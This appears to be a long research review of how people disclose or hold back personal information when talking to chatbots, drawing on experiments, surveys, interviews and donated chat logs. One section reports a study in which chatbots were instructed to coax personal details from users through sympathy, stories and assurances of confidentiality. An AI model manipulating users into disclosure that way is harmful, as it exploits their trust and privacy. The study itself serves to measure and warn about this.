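In 2014, the social psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California interviewed 239 adults in a laboratory using an animated character on a screen, which the researchers call a virtual human. It asked questions like those a clinic asks new patients. According to Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, the team led half of the participants to believe that the interviewer was a computer program and the other half to believe that a person was operating it.

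The team compared the halves on four measures: how much participants said they had feared disclosing things about themselves, how hard they said they had tried to make a good impression, how strongly they showed emotion, and how willing to open up they seemed to observers. On all four, people who thought they were alone with a computer were more open. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* quotes the researchers' explanation, "the sense that no one is observing or judging". In *It’s Only a Computer*, a short paper from the same team, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had expected this of virtual humans that seem supportive and "safe".

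The design is good because everyone had the same interviewer, so its voice or manner can't explain the difference. According to USC Today, people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was listening. But the four measures cover fear, self-presentation, emotion and apparent willingness to disclose, and none of them compares an answer with a medical record, so they can show that people were more open but not that their answers were more accurate.

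Participants also had a human audience whatever they believed, since observers rated them. A chatbot user is in a similar position, because a reviewer might later read what she types even if nobody is reading it live. Lucas's team tested the effect of believing that a person is present, so the study doesn't show whether the thought of a later reader has the same effect. That effect would probably be weaker, because a later reader can't react while she is still deciding what to say.

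Real conversations seem to point the same way. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* (Chin, Song and colleagues, 2023) analyzed messages about sadness and depression that people in eight countries sent to SimSimi, a chatbot for small talk, between 2016 and 2020. About half (49.8%) expressed emotional vulnerability, compared with 7.5% of 1,978 social media posts on the subject. But this mostly compares private conversation with public conversation, since people post for followers and SimSimi doesn't collect its users' names. A fairer test would compare messages to the chatbot with messages to a close friend.

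### A doctor or a chatbot

In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) expected the same result as the virtual interviewer study but found nearly the opposite. They recruited 373 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked each to imagine a mental health consultation with either a doctor in person, a doctor over text chat, or a chatbot. All three groups had the same script, in which the patient feels disconnected from friends and family. The last question is "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?", which doctors use to check for hallucinations.

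Participants then rated how likely they were to disclose private information and how unrestrained they felt. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they had chatted with a machine.

| Imagined listener | Willingness to disclose | Feeling unrestrained | "A machine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor in person | 4.78 | 4.76 | 3.10 |
| Doctor on a text chat | 4.23 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 3.85 | 4.44 | 5.92 |

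People were clearly less willing to confide in the chatbot than in the doctor in person, by 0.93 points (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.43). The gap between the chatbot and the doctor on a text chat was only 0.37 points (−0.09 to 0.83), which could be chance. The paper's abstract says participants were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but the results clearly support this only for the doctor in person. The three groups hardly differed in how unrestrained they felt.

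The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. Participants in the text-chat group saw a doctor's name and a human icon, yet most of them leaned towards thinking they had talked to a machine. For many, the experiment was therefore comparing one machine with another. It can't show how believing in a human listener affects people, which is the question Lucas's team had answered.

Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people distrust chatbots with sensitive data, but they didn't measure trust or privacy concerns. A simpler explanation is that a doctor can examine people and prescribe medicine, so someone who hears voices has more reason to tell a doctor than a chatbot. In the inequality b > p × L, the benefit b is larger with a doctor, so people might tell the doctor more even if they felt equally safe with both. Imagining the conversation also leaves out the embarrassment of describing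 symptoms aloud, which talking to a machine should reduce.

By contrast, *Tapping into Key Drivers* (Kelly, White and colleagues, 2025) cites an online experiment in which people saw less risk to their privacy in an AI provider than in a human doctor. So people may well tell machines more than they tell other people, but the best evidence for this comes from an experiment that removed the human listener and changed nothing else. People in these studies don't reliably prefer a chatbot to a doctor who can treat them.

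### What people learn about their data

The woman with the sleeping tablets knows she is talking to a machine, but she worries about where her words go afterwards. Three teams have studied this worry by writing short scenarios, varying the details, and asking people to react.

Kelly and colleagues asked 216 Australians, most of them women and many of them psychology students, whether they would upload health information to ChatGPT. Each person read two scenarios about physical health and two about mental health, and in one scenario of each pair the information included identifying details such as name and age. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness was 3.45 without those details and 2.59 with them. The difference between physical health (3.20) and mental health (2.84) was less than half as large.

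All four averages fall below the midpoint of 4. One reason may be that every participant first read that ChatGPT stores what users enter and trains future versions on it. Because everyone received this warning, the researchers can't say how much it lowered the scores. Participants also had alternatives, and more than 80% said they would ask somebody or something else for advice, most often a family doctor, a friend or a relative. Public insurance covers medical care in Australia, so patients lose little by not using the chatbot. The answers were collected from August 2023 to March 2024, when ChatGPT was new to most people, and may be out of date.

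Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg (2026), in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, varied more details at once. They described research studies in which people would talk to a chatbot and asked 157 Americans whether they would take part. Each description combined seven settings:

- the topic (medical advice or film recommendations)
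- who runs the chatbot (OpenAI or the National Science Foundation)
- whether the data would be identifiable, partly anonymous or fully anonymous
- how long the researchers would keep it
- whether it would help to train the model
- who else could use it
- whether the researchers would ask again before a new use

The settings allow 864 combinations, and each person judged 12 of them. Overall, participants said yes 61% of the time.

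Anonymity had by far the strongest effect, with a test statistic of 270, compared with 34 for the topic, 19 for further consent and 8 for storage time. One participant wrote that they took part if their data was fully anonymous. Keeping data indefinitely put people off more than keeping it for two months, but four years was not significantly worse than two months. Whether OpenAI or a federal agency ran the chatbot made no detectable difference, perhaps because 84% of participants said they were unaware of the distinction between corporate and independent models.

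To the researchers' surprise, people were more willing to take part when the study would use their data to train the model for personalisation than when it would not use the data for training. The wording probably explains much of this difference, which weakens it as evidence against the idea that training makes people withhold information. The personalisation version promised a benefit, answers tailored "to your specific needs". The version without training said that the data would not improve the model but could be reused for other purposes, which could make readers wonder what those purposes were. The lower willingness appeared mainly when the researchers would also keep the data indefinitely and share it with outside partners.

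Training to make the model more accurate for everyone, which is closer to what chatbot companies do, made no significant difference to willingness. The overall effect of training was also weak, with a test statistic of 6.6 against 270 for anonymity. People probably don't mind training much when they get something for it and nobody can identify them. However, the participants were deciding whether to join a study, and someone might join and then say very little.

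The third team's paper, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025), included the government in its scenarios. The team recruited 300 American ChatGPT users, who each judged 30 short stories in which ChatGPT conversations were shared. The stories varied who received the conversations, where, why, which conversations they were, whether the user had consented, and whether names and other identifying details had been removed. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them.

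The average story scored 38 for appropriateness and 67 for concern, so people disliked sharing in general. Collecting the data without informing the user lowered appropriateness by about 4 points, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2. But replacing a hospital with a government agency lowered it by only 0.2 points. Based on the standard error, the 95% interval for that change is about −2.4 to +1.9, so a large effect is unlikely. Giving "fighting terrorism" as the purpose lowered appropriateness by 1.4 points, which could also be due to chance.

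This is surprising after Penney's survey, in which more people expected to watch their words under government surveillance than under a company's. But Penney asked what people would do, while Tran and colleagues asked how they would judge something that had already happened. Someone who objects to all sharing can give a hospital and a government agency the same low score and still fear only the agency. The random combinations also produced some odd stories, such as a hospital in China receiving conversations about someone's job in order to fight terrorism. After a few of these, participants may have stopped paying attention to the details.

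Tran and colleagues also asked participants what they used ChatGPT for. Although most doubted that their chats would remain private, 47% had discussed health, 35% personal finances and 13% legal matters. People who objected to sharing in the stories were therefore telling ChatGPT sensitive things themselves, so their ratings of what is acceptable are a poor guide to what they type.

### Reminders while people type

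Two research teams gave people a chatbot and recorded what they typed. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), ten computer science students used a copy of ChatGPT for realistic tasks, such as searching a rental contract or sorting customer complaints. The documents contained invented names, addresses and social security numbers. The students didn't know the study was about privacy.

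In the first session, eight of the ten students gave no sign of thinking about privacy and pasted in most of the sensitive details. One left out some details at first but later stopped doing so, and one hardly used the chatbot. None of them looked for the privacy settings. In the second session, one to four days later, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal information. It listed the details it had found and offered to delete them, replace them with false ones, or make them vaguer.

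This time eight students disguised some or all of the flagged details. After seeing the panel, four also began deleting details by hand before sending their messages. But only one looked for sensitive information that the panel had missed, such as bank account numbers. The others seem to have relied on the panel to identify what was private.

The students' comments while they worked are more informative than these counts. They mostly asked themselves whether the chatbot needed a detail to do the task. One kept names in because the summary would make no sense without them, and another was happy to remove dates of birth from a car lease because they were irrelevant to the question. They also cared about effort, and one avoided false names to save changing them all back in the answer. Privacy calculus describes a similar weighing of each detail, but the students began it only when something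 interrupted them.

One student reacted in the opposite way and stopped disguising anything after switching off training and the chatbot's memory, explaining that the company would "lose a lot of money if they actually train on it". The promise about data made this student less careful, as one would expect of someone weighing risks.

With ten students, the study can show that such reactions exist but not how common they are. Everyone saw the panel in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. The panel warned about the content of a message but didn't mention that anyone might read it.

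In a larger trial, *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews, including whether they had hidden it. Afterwards, 62 people could edit the transcript freely, 60 could edit it with a program that highlighted identifying details and suggested replacements, and 66 could not edit it. Those in the two editing groups knew from the start that they would be able to edit.

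With the program's help, people removed 41% of the identifying details they had given. Those who edited freely, without the program, ended up with 3% more than before, because some added to their answers. The researchers concluded that the highlighted suggestions made people aware of what they had revealed, and that the quality of the answers didn't suffer. On a scale from 0 to 8, the quality score was 4.95 with the program's help, 4.92 with no editing and 5.24 with free editing. The paper reports no significant difference, but its confidence intervals imply that the score for free editing was significantly higher than the other two.

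The published figures also suggest that people who had the program's help may have been more cautious before any editing. Their final transcripts had 0.107 identifying details per message. If they had removed 41%, they started with about 0.18, compared with about 0.25 in the other two groups. They knew during the interview that a program would analyze their answers for privacy, and that may have made them more careful, which would be a small chilling effect. The researchers didn't test this gap, so it may also be due to chance. The calculation also assumes that the paper counted details the same way for the 0.107 and the 41%.

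Any caution people showed was about being identified. In the assisted group, people edited 48% of their messages about education and almost none about their attitudes to AI or their hidden use of it. This is partly because the program looked for names, places and dates. But the free editors, who could have deleted embarrassing admissions, changed only 1% to 3% of their messages on any topic. The three teams that used scenarios also found that people respond strongly to whether somebody can identify them. A user who trusts that her name has been removed might well leave in embarrassing details, such as the wine she drinks.

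### Chatbots that ask for personal details

Caution also depends on how the chatbot behaves. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, and told them only that the study was about their experience of talking to it. A quarter of the participants talked to an ordinary chatbot. The rest talked to chatbots instructed to seek personal information in one of three ways. The direct chatbots asked for it. The "user-benefits" chatbots answered the person's question and then asked. The reciprocal chatbots also responded with sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, and assured users of confidentiality.

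All three kinds of chatbot that asked for personal information collected significantly more of it than the ordinary chatbot, which is unsurprising because the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for any. More than 90% of people who talked to the chatbots that asked revealed something. When the researchers invited people to fill in a form before the chat, in return for a more personal experience, only 24% did. People find it easier to leave a form blank than to ignore a question in conversation. Most of what people revealed was fairly harmless, such as age, hobbies and country.

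The comparison between the styles is more useful, since the three kinds of chatbot asked for personal information about equally often. The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected the most, but people found them intrusive. One participant felt "like I was being interrogated". The reciprocal chatbots collected less, and people rated them about as trustworthy and as safe for their privacy as the ordinary one. So the sympathetic chatbots got people to reveal more than usual without feeling that they were taking a risk.

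It also led them to lie less. Zhan and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had given false information, then checked a random sample of 140 against Prolific's records of its members' details, such as age, gender and country. Of the 70 who admitted giving false information, the researchers could check 41, and 40 of them had done so. Of the 70 who said they had been truthful, the researchers could check 20, of whom 17 had told the truth and three had lied. The self-reports were therefore mostly reliable.

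| Style of chatbot | Personal information it collected | Confirmed cases of false details (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Very little | 3 |
| Reciprocal | More | 4 |
| Direct | Most | 16 |
| User-benefits | Most | 17 |

The differences between the groups are large, but the 40 cases can't be used to estimate how often people lied, because the researchers deliberately sampled people who had admitted lying. People who told the sympathetic chatbot less also gave the researchers less to check. Still, participants as a whole reported lying less to the reciprocal chatbots than to the pushier ones, and such reports seem to have been mostly accurate, based on the records.

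This is the best available evidence of misrepresentation to a chatbot. Some participants admitted to it, including one who gave the name Josh and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons". Others answered vaguely, giving a continent instead of a country or an age range instead of an age. A person weighing risks would tell lies like these. But the researchers could check only facts of this kind. Prolific has no record of how much its members drink, so a lie about that would have gone unnoticed.

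The lies are also odd because they hid nothing from the researchers. Participants had entered their Prolific ID before the chat, and Prolific already had the true answers. They may have forgotten this, or thought someone else had made the chatbot. Some may have resented the questions, as reactance would predict. One participant told a chatbot that it didn't need the information because it was "just an AI".

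Zhan and colleagues interpret the results as a warning about malicious chatbots. The results also matter for surveillance, because popular assistants are friendly and sympathetic too, though nobody has instructed them to collect personal details. A user who has read an alarming news story might begin a conversation cautiously but forget the story after a few kind replies. If so, a reminder would work best just before a disclosure, and a privacy policy accepted months earlier would do little. The trial doesn't test this, because none of its participants received a warning about who might read the chat.

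### A notice that someone may be reading

The most direct experiment would tell a random half of chatbot users that a person may read their chat, then compare what the two halves say. No one seems to have run it. A search of preprints since June 2025 found no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. The studies described here all changed something else, such as the listener, the scenario, the chatbot's manner or the tools for hiding details.

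Such a test is practical. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment that showed people a notice before they talked to a chatbot. About 500 people saw a label saying that it was an AI, about 500 were told that it was meant to persuade them, and about 500 saw no notice. The chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was meant to persuade them, so a short notice can change how people respond to a conversation.

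Only 79% of the participants who had read about the persuasive intention remembered it afterwards, and 29.5% of those who had seen no notice remembered seeing an AI label. The control group in a monitoring experiment might likewise believe that it had read a warning. Many of its members would suspect monitoring anyway, since the ChatGPT users whom Tran and colleagues surveyed gave an average of only 40 out of 100 to the statement that their chats would stay private. The experiment would then measure the effect of one more reminder, as the Swiss study of surveillance stories did.

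The study would also have to be large. With 500 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.18 standard deviations, but the Swiss effect on sharing opinions was smaller.

Above all, the researchers would need to know what people left out. They could borrow a method from the studies of soldiers and ask participants about their drinking and medicines on an anonymous form. A week later, the same people would ask a chatbot whether they could safely take a sleeping tablet, and half of them would first read that staff may review the conversation. The researchers could then count how many drinkers in each half mentioned alcohol, how many lied about it, and how many decided not to ask.

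## What chatbot users say they hold back

Asking people is the simplest way to find out what they keep from chatbots. If a woman decides not to mention her drinking, the chat won't show that decision, but she can tell a researcher about it. However, people who fear being watched may also be careful with researchers. The surveys with the best samples ask the fewest questions about holding back.

### People who stay away

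Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) draws on a nationally representative February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. Pew asked the 51% who never use chatbots whether each of five possible reasons was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% |
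| Don't trust the answers to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 14% |

Roughly 28% of American adults avoid chatbots and call privacy a major reason, but far fewer would start using them if the worry disappeared. Lack of interest was at least a minor reason for 83% of non-users. The other 17% might be interested, but even if privacy worried all of them, they would make up only about 9% of adults. The rest of the non-users see little to gain from a chatbot, so a slight worry is enough to keep them away. But some people may have lost interest because they were worried.

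Pew's question also doesn't specify who might misuse the information, so a non-user who fears hackers would give the same answer as one who fears the police.

### People who confide

The best survey of people who confide in chatbots is *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,000 American adults for it in May 2026, all of whom had used AI for a social or personal purpose in the past six months. Among adults online, 27% had done so. This broad definition covers asking for advice about a marriage, but also using a chatbot for entertainment, which was the most common of these uses.

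Of the 1,000 respondents, 39% had told an AI system things they would not tell other people. That is about 11% of American adults online. Although 73% agreed that they were open and honest with AI, only 31% trusted completely or quite a lot that their conversations were private.

The 39% includes anyone who had told a chatbot even one secret, and some of the secrets were minor. In a selection of examples published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, people had told chatbots about miscarriages, self-harm and affairs, but also about songs they were embarrassed to like and dishes they only pretended to be good at cooking. Most of those who gave a reason said that a machine wouldn't judge them.

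A few users were avoiding consequences. One person with bipolar II disorder told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but kept them from a therapist, who might "force me into inpatient therapy". Fear of intervention was a reason for this person to use the chatbot, which seemed less likely to act. Several others refused to repeat their secrets in the survey. One explained that "people are going to read this", and seems to have assumed that nobody reads the chats.

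DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products and runs its own private chatbot service, found a similar figure in its *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026. Respondents came from an online panel with quotas for age, gender and region, and the results were not weighted. Among those who used AI, 32% had told it something they had kept from people such as friends, parents or doctors.

### What people refuse to share

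In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans who used chatbots for health purposes how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. *Mixed comfort levels sharing personal health information with chatbots* reports that 29% would be extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. Many in the last group presumably keep their questions general.

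Two academic surveys have asked chatbot users about particular kinds of information. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues) surveyed 211 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a month, recruited through Prolific without any mention of privacy. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen) surveyed 267 American users, recruited through social media, friends and colleagues. The American sample is weaker because it is young, highly educated and drawn partly from the researchers' own networks.

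| Kind of information | British users "not at all willing" to share it | American users hesitant to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank details (UK), credit card number (US) | 93% | 95% |
| Contact details (UK), phone number (US) | 66% | 83% |
| Budget and purchases (UK), income (US) | 28% | 29% |
| Health or medical information | 21% | 70% |
| Sexual orientation | 14% | 19% |

People in both countries guard their bank card and phone numbers more closely than information about their health or sexual orientation. A thief can use a card number, and a stranger can use a phone number to identify whose chat it is.

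The surveys' results differ most on health, partly because the questions differed. Malki and colleagues told people to assume the information was relevant to their task, while Gumusel and colleagues asked people to tick whatever they were most hesitant to share, without mentioning a task. Someone who sees no reason to give a chatbot her medical history would tick health but may still describe a rash when she has one. Malki and colleagues' figure rises from 21% to 53% if the second-lowest answer is counted. Americans may also worry more because their insurers and employers have a financial interest in their health.

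Gumusel and colleagues seem to have misread some of their own results. They asked which details people would hesitate to share, and 35% ticked a favourite family member while only 5% ticked a favourite snack. People were evidently more guarded about their relatives, but the paper describes them as generally willing to share relationship details, such as a favourite family member. The paper's claim that LGBTQ+ users are more likely to share their income and postal address may come from the same mistake, which makes it unreliable.

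### Whom people fear

The person or company that people fear depends on what they are asking about. Malki and colleagues described ten things that could happen to someone's chats and asked people whether they had thought of each one before and how much it concerned them. These are six of the ten:

| What happens to the chats | Had thought of it before | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers leak them with names and email addresses | 52% | 63% |
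| A company uses budgeting questions to predict behaviour, which affects a credit score | 20% | 59% |
| A company sells health insights to advertisers | 39% | 52% |
| The authorities use them as evidence in a criminal investigation | 46% | 29% |
| The developer's staff read them | 40% | 25% |
| The company trains its models on them | 76% | 9% |

These people worried less about human review and police access, the two most direct forms of surveillance on the list, than about hackers and marketers. That is reasonable, since few of them expect to be suspects. But the average doesn't reflect the minority who do have something to fear from the law.

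For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 women and four non-binary people from that minority, all of whom had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Half of the 18 lived in states that now ban abortion, after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022.

Fifteen of the 18 participants felt comfortable or neutral about asking a chatbot about reproductive health in general. One pointed out that anyone who saw the data would find only "a normal human being" asking ordinary questions. But 12 often felt differently about abortion. Nine worried that the government might watch such conversations, and some imagined that the chatbot could combine certain words with a user's location and flag her as a criminal.

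In the states that ban abortion, six people said they would not ask a chatbot about it because of the legal risk, and two said they had asked or would. In the states where it is legal, five would ask and four would not. Some of those four also avoided chatbots because they preferred more reliable sources. The difference between the two groups is in the direction one would expect if people weigh the risk of a penalty, but with so few people it could easily be chance.

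One woman in Washington, where abortion is legal, worried about being misunderstood. Someone might ask about abortion out of curiosity, she said, and later have a miscarriage that looks suspicious because of the earlier question. Her worry fits Schauer's argument about error, since she had done nothing wrong but feared being misjudged. A participant in Virginia, where abortion is also legal, created a separate account and used a private browser and a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, just to ask about period cramps. A woman in Ohio, where abortion is legal too, described her symptoms to Gemini while having an abortion at home because she badly needed to know how much bleeding should worry her.

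Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who talked to chatbots about their mental health at least monthly. Thirteen worried about their chats reaching employers, insurers or other outsiders, and five worried about hackers. One woman feared that her problems might count against her in job applications. An interviewee who was ashamed of his weight, however, said that anyone who got hold of his data would be disappointed. Others also thought their feelings were of little use to anybody, and one man cared more about his financial information.

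Differences between groups are less consistent than differences between topics. British women were less willing than men to share their sexual orientation, spending and photos, but in the Elon survey women were as likely as men to call themselves open and honest (74% and 72%). Elon respondents aged 45 and over were much less likely than younger ones to trust the privacy of their chats (20% against 37%), but almost as likely to call themselves open (70% against 75%). Gumusel and colleagues, however, found that people aged 35 to 44 and over 55 saw less privacy risk than those under 25, and that LGBTQ+ users saw less risk than heterosexual users. The second result is surprising because LGBTQ+ users have more to lose from exposure, and it may be peculiar to the sample. Two people interviewed by Kaleva and colleagues did fear legal trouble over conversations about sexual orientation or gender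 identity.

### How people protect themselves

Most people who protect themselves do it by changing what they type. These are the habits they reported:

| Habit | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Leaving out names, places, ages or health details | 27% of the British users removed sensitive details; 15 of the 18 people in the reproductive health interviews held something back |
| Asking in general terms | Several people in both sets of interviews |
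| Asking about an invented person | One woman in the mental health interviews |
| Using a separate account | Two people in the reproductive health interviews |
| Deleting chats | 31% of the British users; six people in the reproductive health interviews |
| Turning off training | 7% of the British users |

One woman asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discussed her own troubles as if they were the character's. A simpler way to disguise a personal question is to claim to be asking for a friend. One participant in Indiana, which bans abortion, really was asking for a friend when she looked for nearby clinics and gave her own location. In a log, her question would look the same as one from someone who was pretending.

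Some people didn't ask at all. One woman in Tennessee wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but decided against it because she didn't want to share that information. Tennessee bans abortion, so she may have feared legal consequences, but she didn't say so.

People in these studies left details out much more often than they gave false ones. Nobody in either set of interviews is reported to have given a chatbot false medical facts, though people may be reluctant to admit lying. Britons rarely signed up under a false name or an anonymous email address. The highest figure comes from Malwarebytes' *90% of people don't trust AI with their data* (2026), in which 38% said they used fake data online whenever possible. Malwarebytes sells security software, it surveyed 1,235 readers of its own newsletter, and the question wasn't specifically about chatbots. The woman with the book character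 fits the earlier prediction that people who weigh risks will lie about who a question is about before they lie about facts the answer depends on.

### Why worried people still confide

These answers seem contradictory. In the American academic survey, 61% of respondents were uncomfortable sharing personal data with chatbots, but 73% of the Elon respondents said they were open and honest. Many people in Tran and colleagues' experiment had discussed their health with ChatGPT even though they doubted their chats would stay private.

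Part of the explanation is that these are different people. The 28% of adults who avoid chatbots partly for privacy can't be among the 11% of online adults who tell them secrets. The same sorting happens among users. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, give the Elon answers separately for light, moderate and heavy users of AI:

| Use of AI | Trust completely or quite a lot that chats are private | Don't trust it at all | Say they are open and honest |
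|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 45% | 46% |
| Moderate | 24% | 24% | 69% |
| High | 47% | 13% | 84% |

People who trust chatbots may use them more, or frequent use may build trust. Either way, a survey of regular users will include too many trusting people. A survey of security newsletter readers will have the opposite bias.

But this can't be the whole explanation. If 73% are open and only 31% have much trust, at least 42% must be open without much trust. At a minimum, about 12% call themselves open and honest while trusting the privacy of their chats only a little or not at all, and the true share is probably larger. Rainie and Husser could calculate it, since the same people answered both questions, but their tables don't show how the answers overlap.

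Ignorance of the law accounts for some of the rest. In DuckDuckGo's survey, only 25% knew that courts or the police can demand AI chats. Seven of the 21 people in the mental health interviews believed that HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records, protected what they typed, but it generally doesn't apply to chatbots like ChatGPT. One woman assumed that accepting the terms meant agreeing to something like a therapist's confidentiality form.

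Malki and colleagues found similar mistakes about privacy settings. Asked what happens after a user opts out of training, 54% correctly said that the company stops using new chats but the model keeps what it has learned. 36% thought the model would also forget what it had learned, and 10% thought the setting did nothing. Most people (76%) expected a deleted chat to be permanently erased at once, but OpenAI can take up to 30 days. About 43% expected the model to lose what it had learned from the chat within days. People who believe this may type more freely because they think they can erase what they shared.

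Not knowing what happens to their data can also make people too cautious. Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 18 people, and 15 thought the company would probably keep copies of what they deleted. One interviewee in Tennessee said that people in states that ban abortion should assume their data go "straight to the authorities".

The evidence is mixed on whether people stop confiding in chatbots once they learn what can happen to their data, as would be expected if ignorance were their main reason for confiding. Only two of Kaleva's interviewees considered every reproductive topic too sensitive for a chatbot, and both had a technical background. But after Malki's respondents read about police access, 93% thought it possible and 54% were still only slightly concerned or not concerned. The Austrian students who watched videos about data collection became more worried but did not change their behaviour.

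Resignation is only one reason people take no precautions with chatbots. Eleven of Kwesi's 21 interviewees took none, and five of those said protecting themselves was pointless. Seven said the relief they got at the time mattered more than a distant harm, and five hoped their data would improve AI for others. Some gave more than one reason, but weighing the benefits was at least as common as giving up. Malki and colleagues also found that distrust of the companies made some people more careful, while others decided their data was already "all over the Internet".

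People who feel resigned about their personal data can still hold back from AI tools. In the Malwarebytes survey, 63% felt resigned about their personal data and 88% said they didn't freely share personal information with AI tools, so at least half must have said both. The sample is too unusual to show how common this is.

The rest of the contradiction comes from how the survey questions are worded. People probably think of their bank details and address when a survey mentions "personal information", and of their marriage when it asks what they tell AI and nobody else. Someone can withhold the first kind of information and confide the second in the same conversation, as several interviewees described doing. One of Kwesi's participants shared most of her thoughts after removing anything that could identify her, and others who did the same felt far more comfortable talking about their emotions.

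For the woman with the sleeping tablets, this would mean mentioning the wine but leaving out her name and town. She would get a better answer than if she hid the wine, but less protection than she might expect, because her account probably includes her real email address and her former husband's lawyer would already know whose chats he was demanding.

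## What chat logs show and what training data may miss

Chat logs record what people actually typed, which may differ from what they say in surveys. Companies hold nearly all of these logs, but some users have agreed to publish their chats, and others have donated their complete histories to researchers. The published and donated chats contain a lot of private information. They don't include what users decided not to type, and that is also missing from the chats companies use to train models.

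### What people type

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) was an early count of personal disclosures in WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations. WildChat's creators had offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations shared. The team searched 5,000 English conversations, each from a different internet address, with a program that detects names, email addresses and other identifying details. They then had GPT-4 label the topics.

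The program flagged something in over 70% of the queries, but this is a poor measure of self-disclosure because most of the flagged items were names of people and organisations, including characters in stories. Of the translation requests, 48% contained identifying details, presumably often somebody else's, since people paste in letters and emails. The topics are more informative. Of the 5,000 conversations, 6.3% were sexual or erotic, 4.1% were about health, 3.3% about personal relationships, and 2.0% about emotions or mental health.

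WildChat's users may not resemble other chatbot users. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some of them used it to hide from OpenAI, which could have blocked their internet addresses for forbidden requests. So people who had agreed to publication may have typed things they would never have typed under their own account. Similarly, in the experiments on willingness to join chatbot studies, anonymity mattered far more than what happened to the data. The team also examined ShareGPT, a collection of individual conversations that users chose to make public. It consisted mostly of explanations, factual questions and code, perhaps because people publish the chats they don't mind strangers reading.

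Newer studies use donated histories, which include chats that nobody meant to publish. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analyzed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The donors, recruited through the crowdwork site Clickworker, uploaded everything they had asked ChatGPT up to February 2026. The researchers used a language model to check each conversation for health information and found some in 21%.

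About two-thirds of these disclosures were mild, such as an age or occupation that gave context to a question, or a diet or exercise routine. Another 16% described symptoms, and 8% (about 1.7% of all the conversations) concerned a stigmatised matter such as mental illness, reproductive health or drug use. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports personal information of any kind in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from the same donated histories. Estimates of how much people tell chatbots can therefore range from 2% to 35%, depending on what the researchers count.

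*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which uses donated logs from another group of ChatGPT users, reports that users revealed personal data in over 35% of exchanges when they treated the chatbot as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant. It also found personal data in 51% of conversations about health. In the other 49%, people asked their question without saying anything about themselves. Some may have been cautious, while others may just have wanted to know how a vaccine works.

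Zaman and Hoque's comparison of countries has the same problem. They rated 5.5% of Brazilian conversations as posing a high or extreme privacy risk, compared with 3.2% in Pakistan, and suggest that Pakistanis keep health matters within the family. But India also had 3.2% and Nigeria 3.4%, so Brazil's higher rate is what needs explaining. The researchers point to long waits in Brazil's public health system, but Brazilians could also be less afraid of being watched, which would produce the same pattern in the logs.

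Donors are also unusual. Someone who hands over their whole ChatGPT history for a small payment is unlikely to be very worried about who reads it, and a donor could delete the most sensitive chats first. These histories probably make the average user look more open than they are.

### What ChatGPT remembers and what a model can guess

ChatGPT can also keep information that its user never asked it to keep. Its memory feature stores short notes about a user and draws on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data donated by 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested copies under European privacy law. ChatGPT had stored 2,050 memories about 65 of these people. Only 84 of the memories followed a message containing words such as "remember", "store" or "note that". ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without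 a detected request.

Some of the 96% of memories may have been welcome. Someone who writes "always answer me in Italian" uses none of the trigger words but would probably be glad if ChatGPT kept the instruction. Zaman and Hoque repeated the test on 7,051 memories from 766 of their donors, adding phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowing for spelling mistakes. They found that ChatGPT had saved 95% unasked, so the result holds in a much larger group, though the test has the same weakness.

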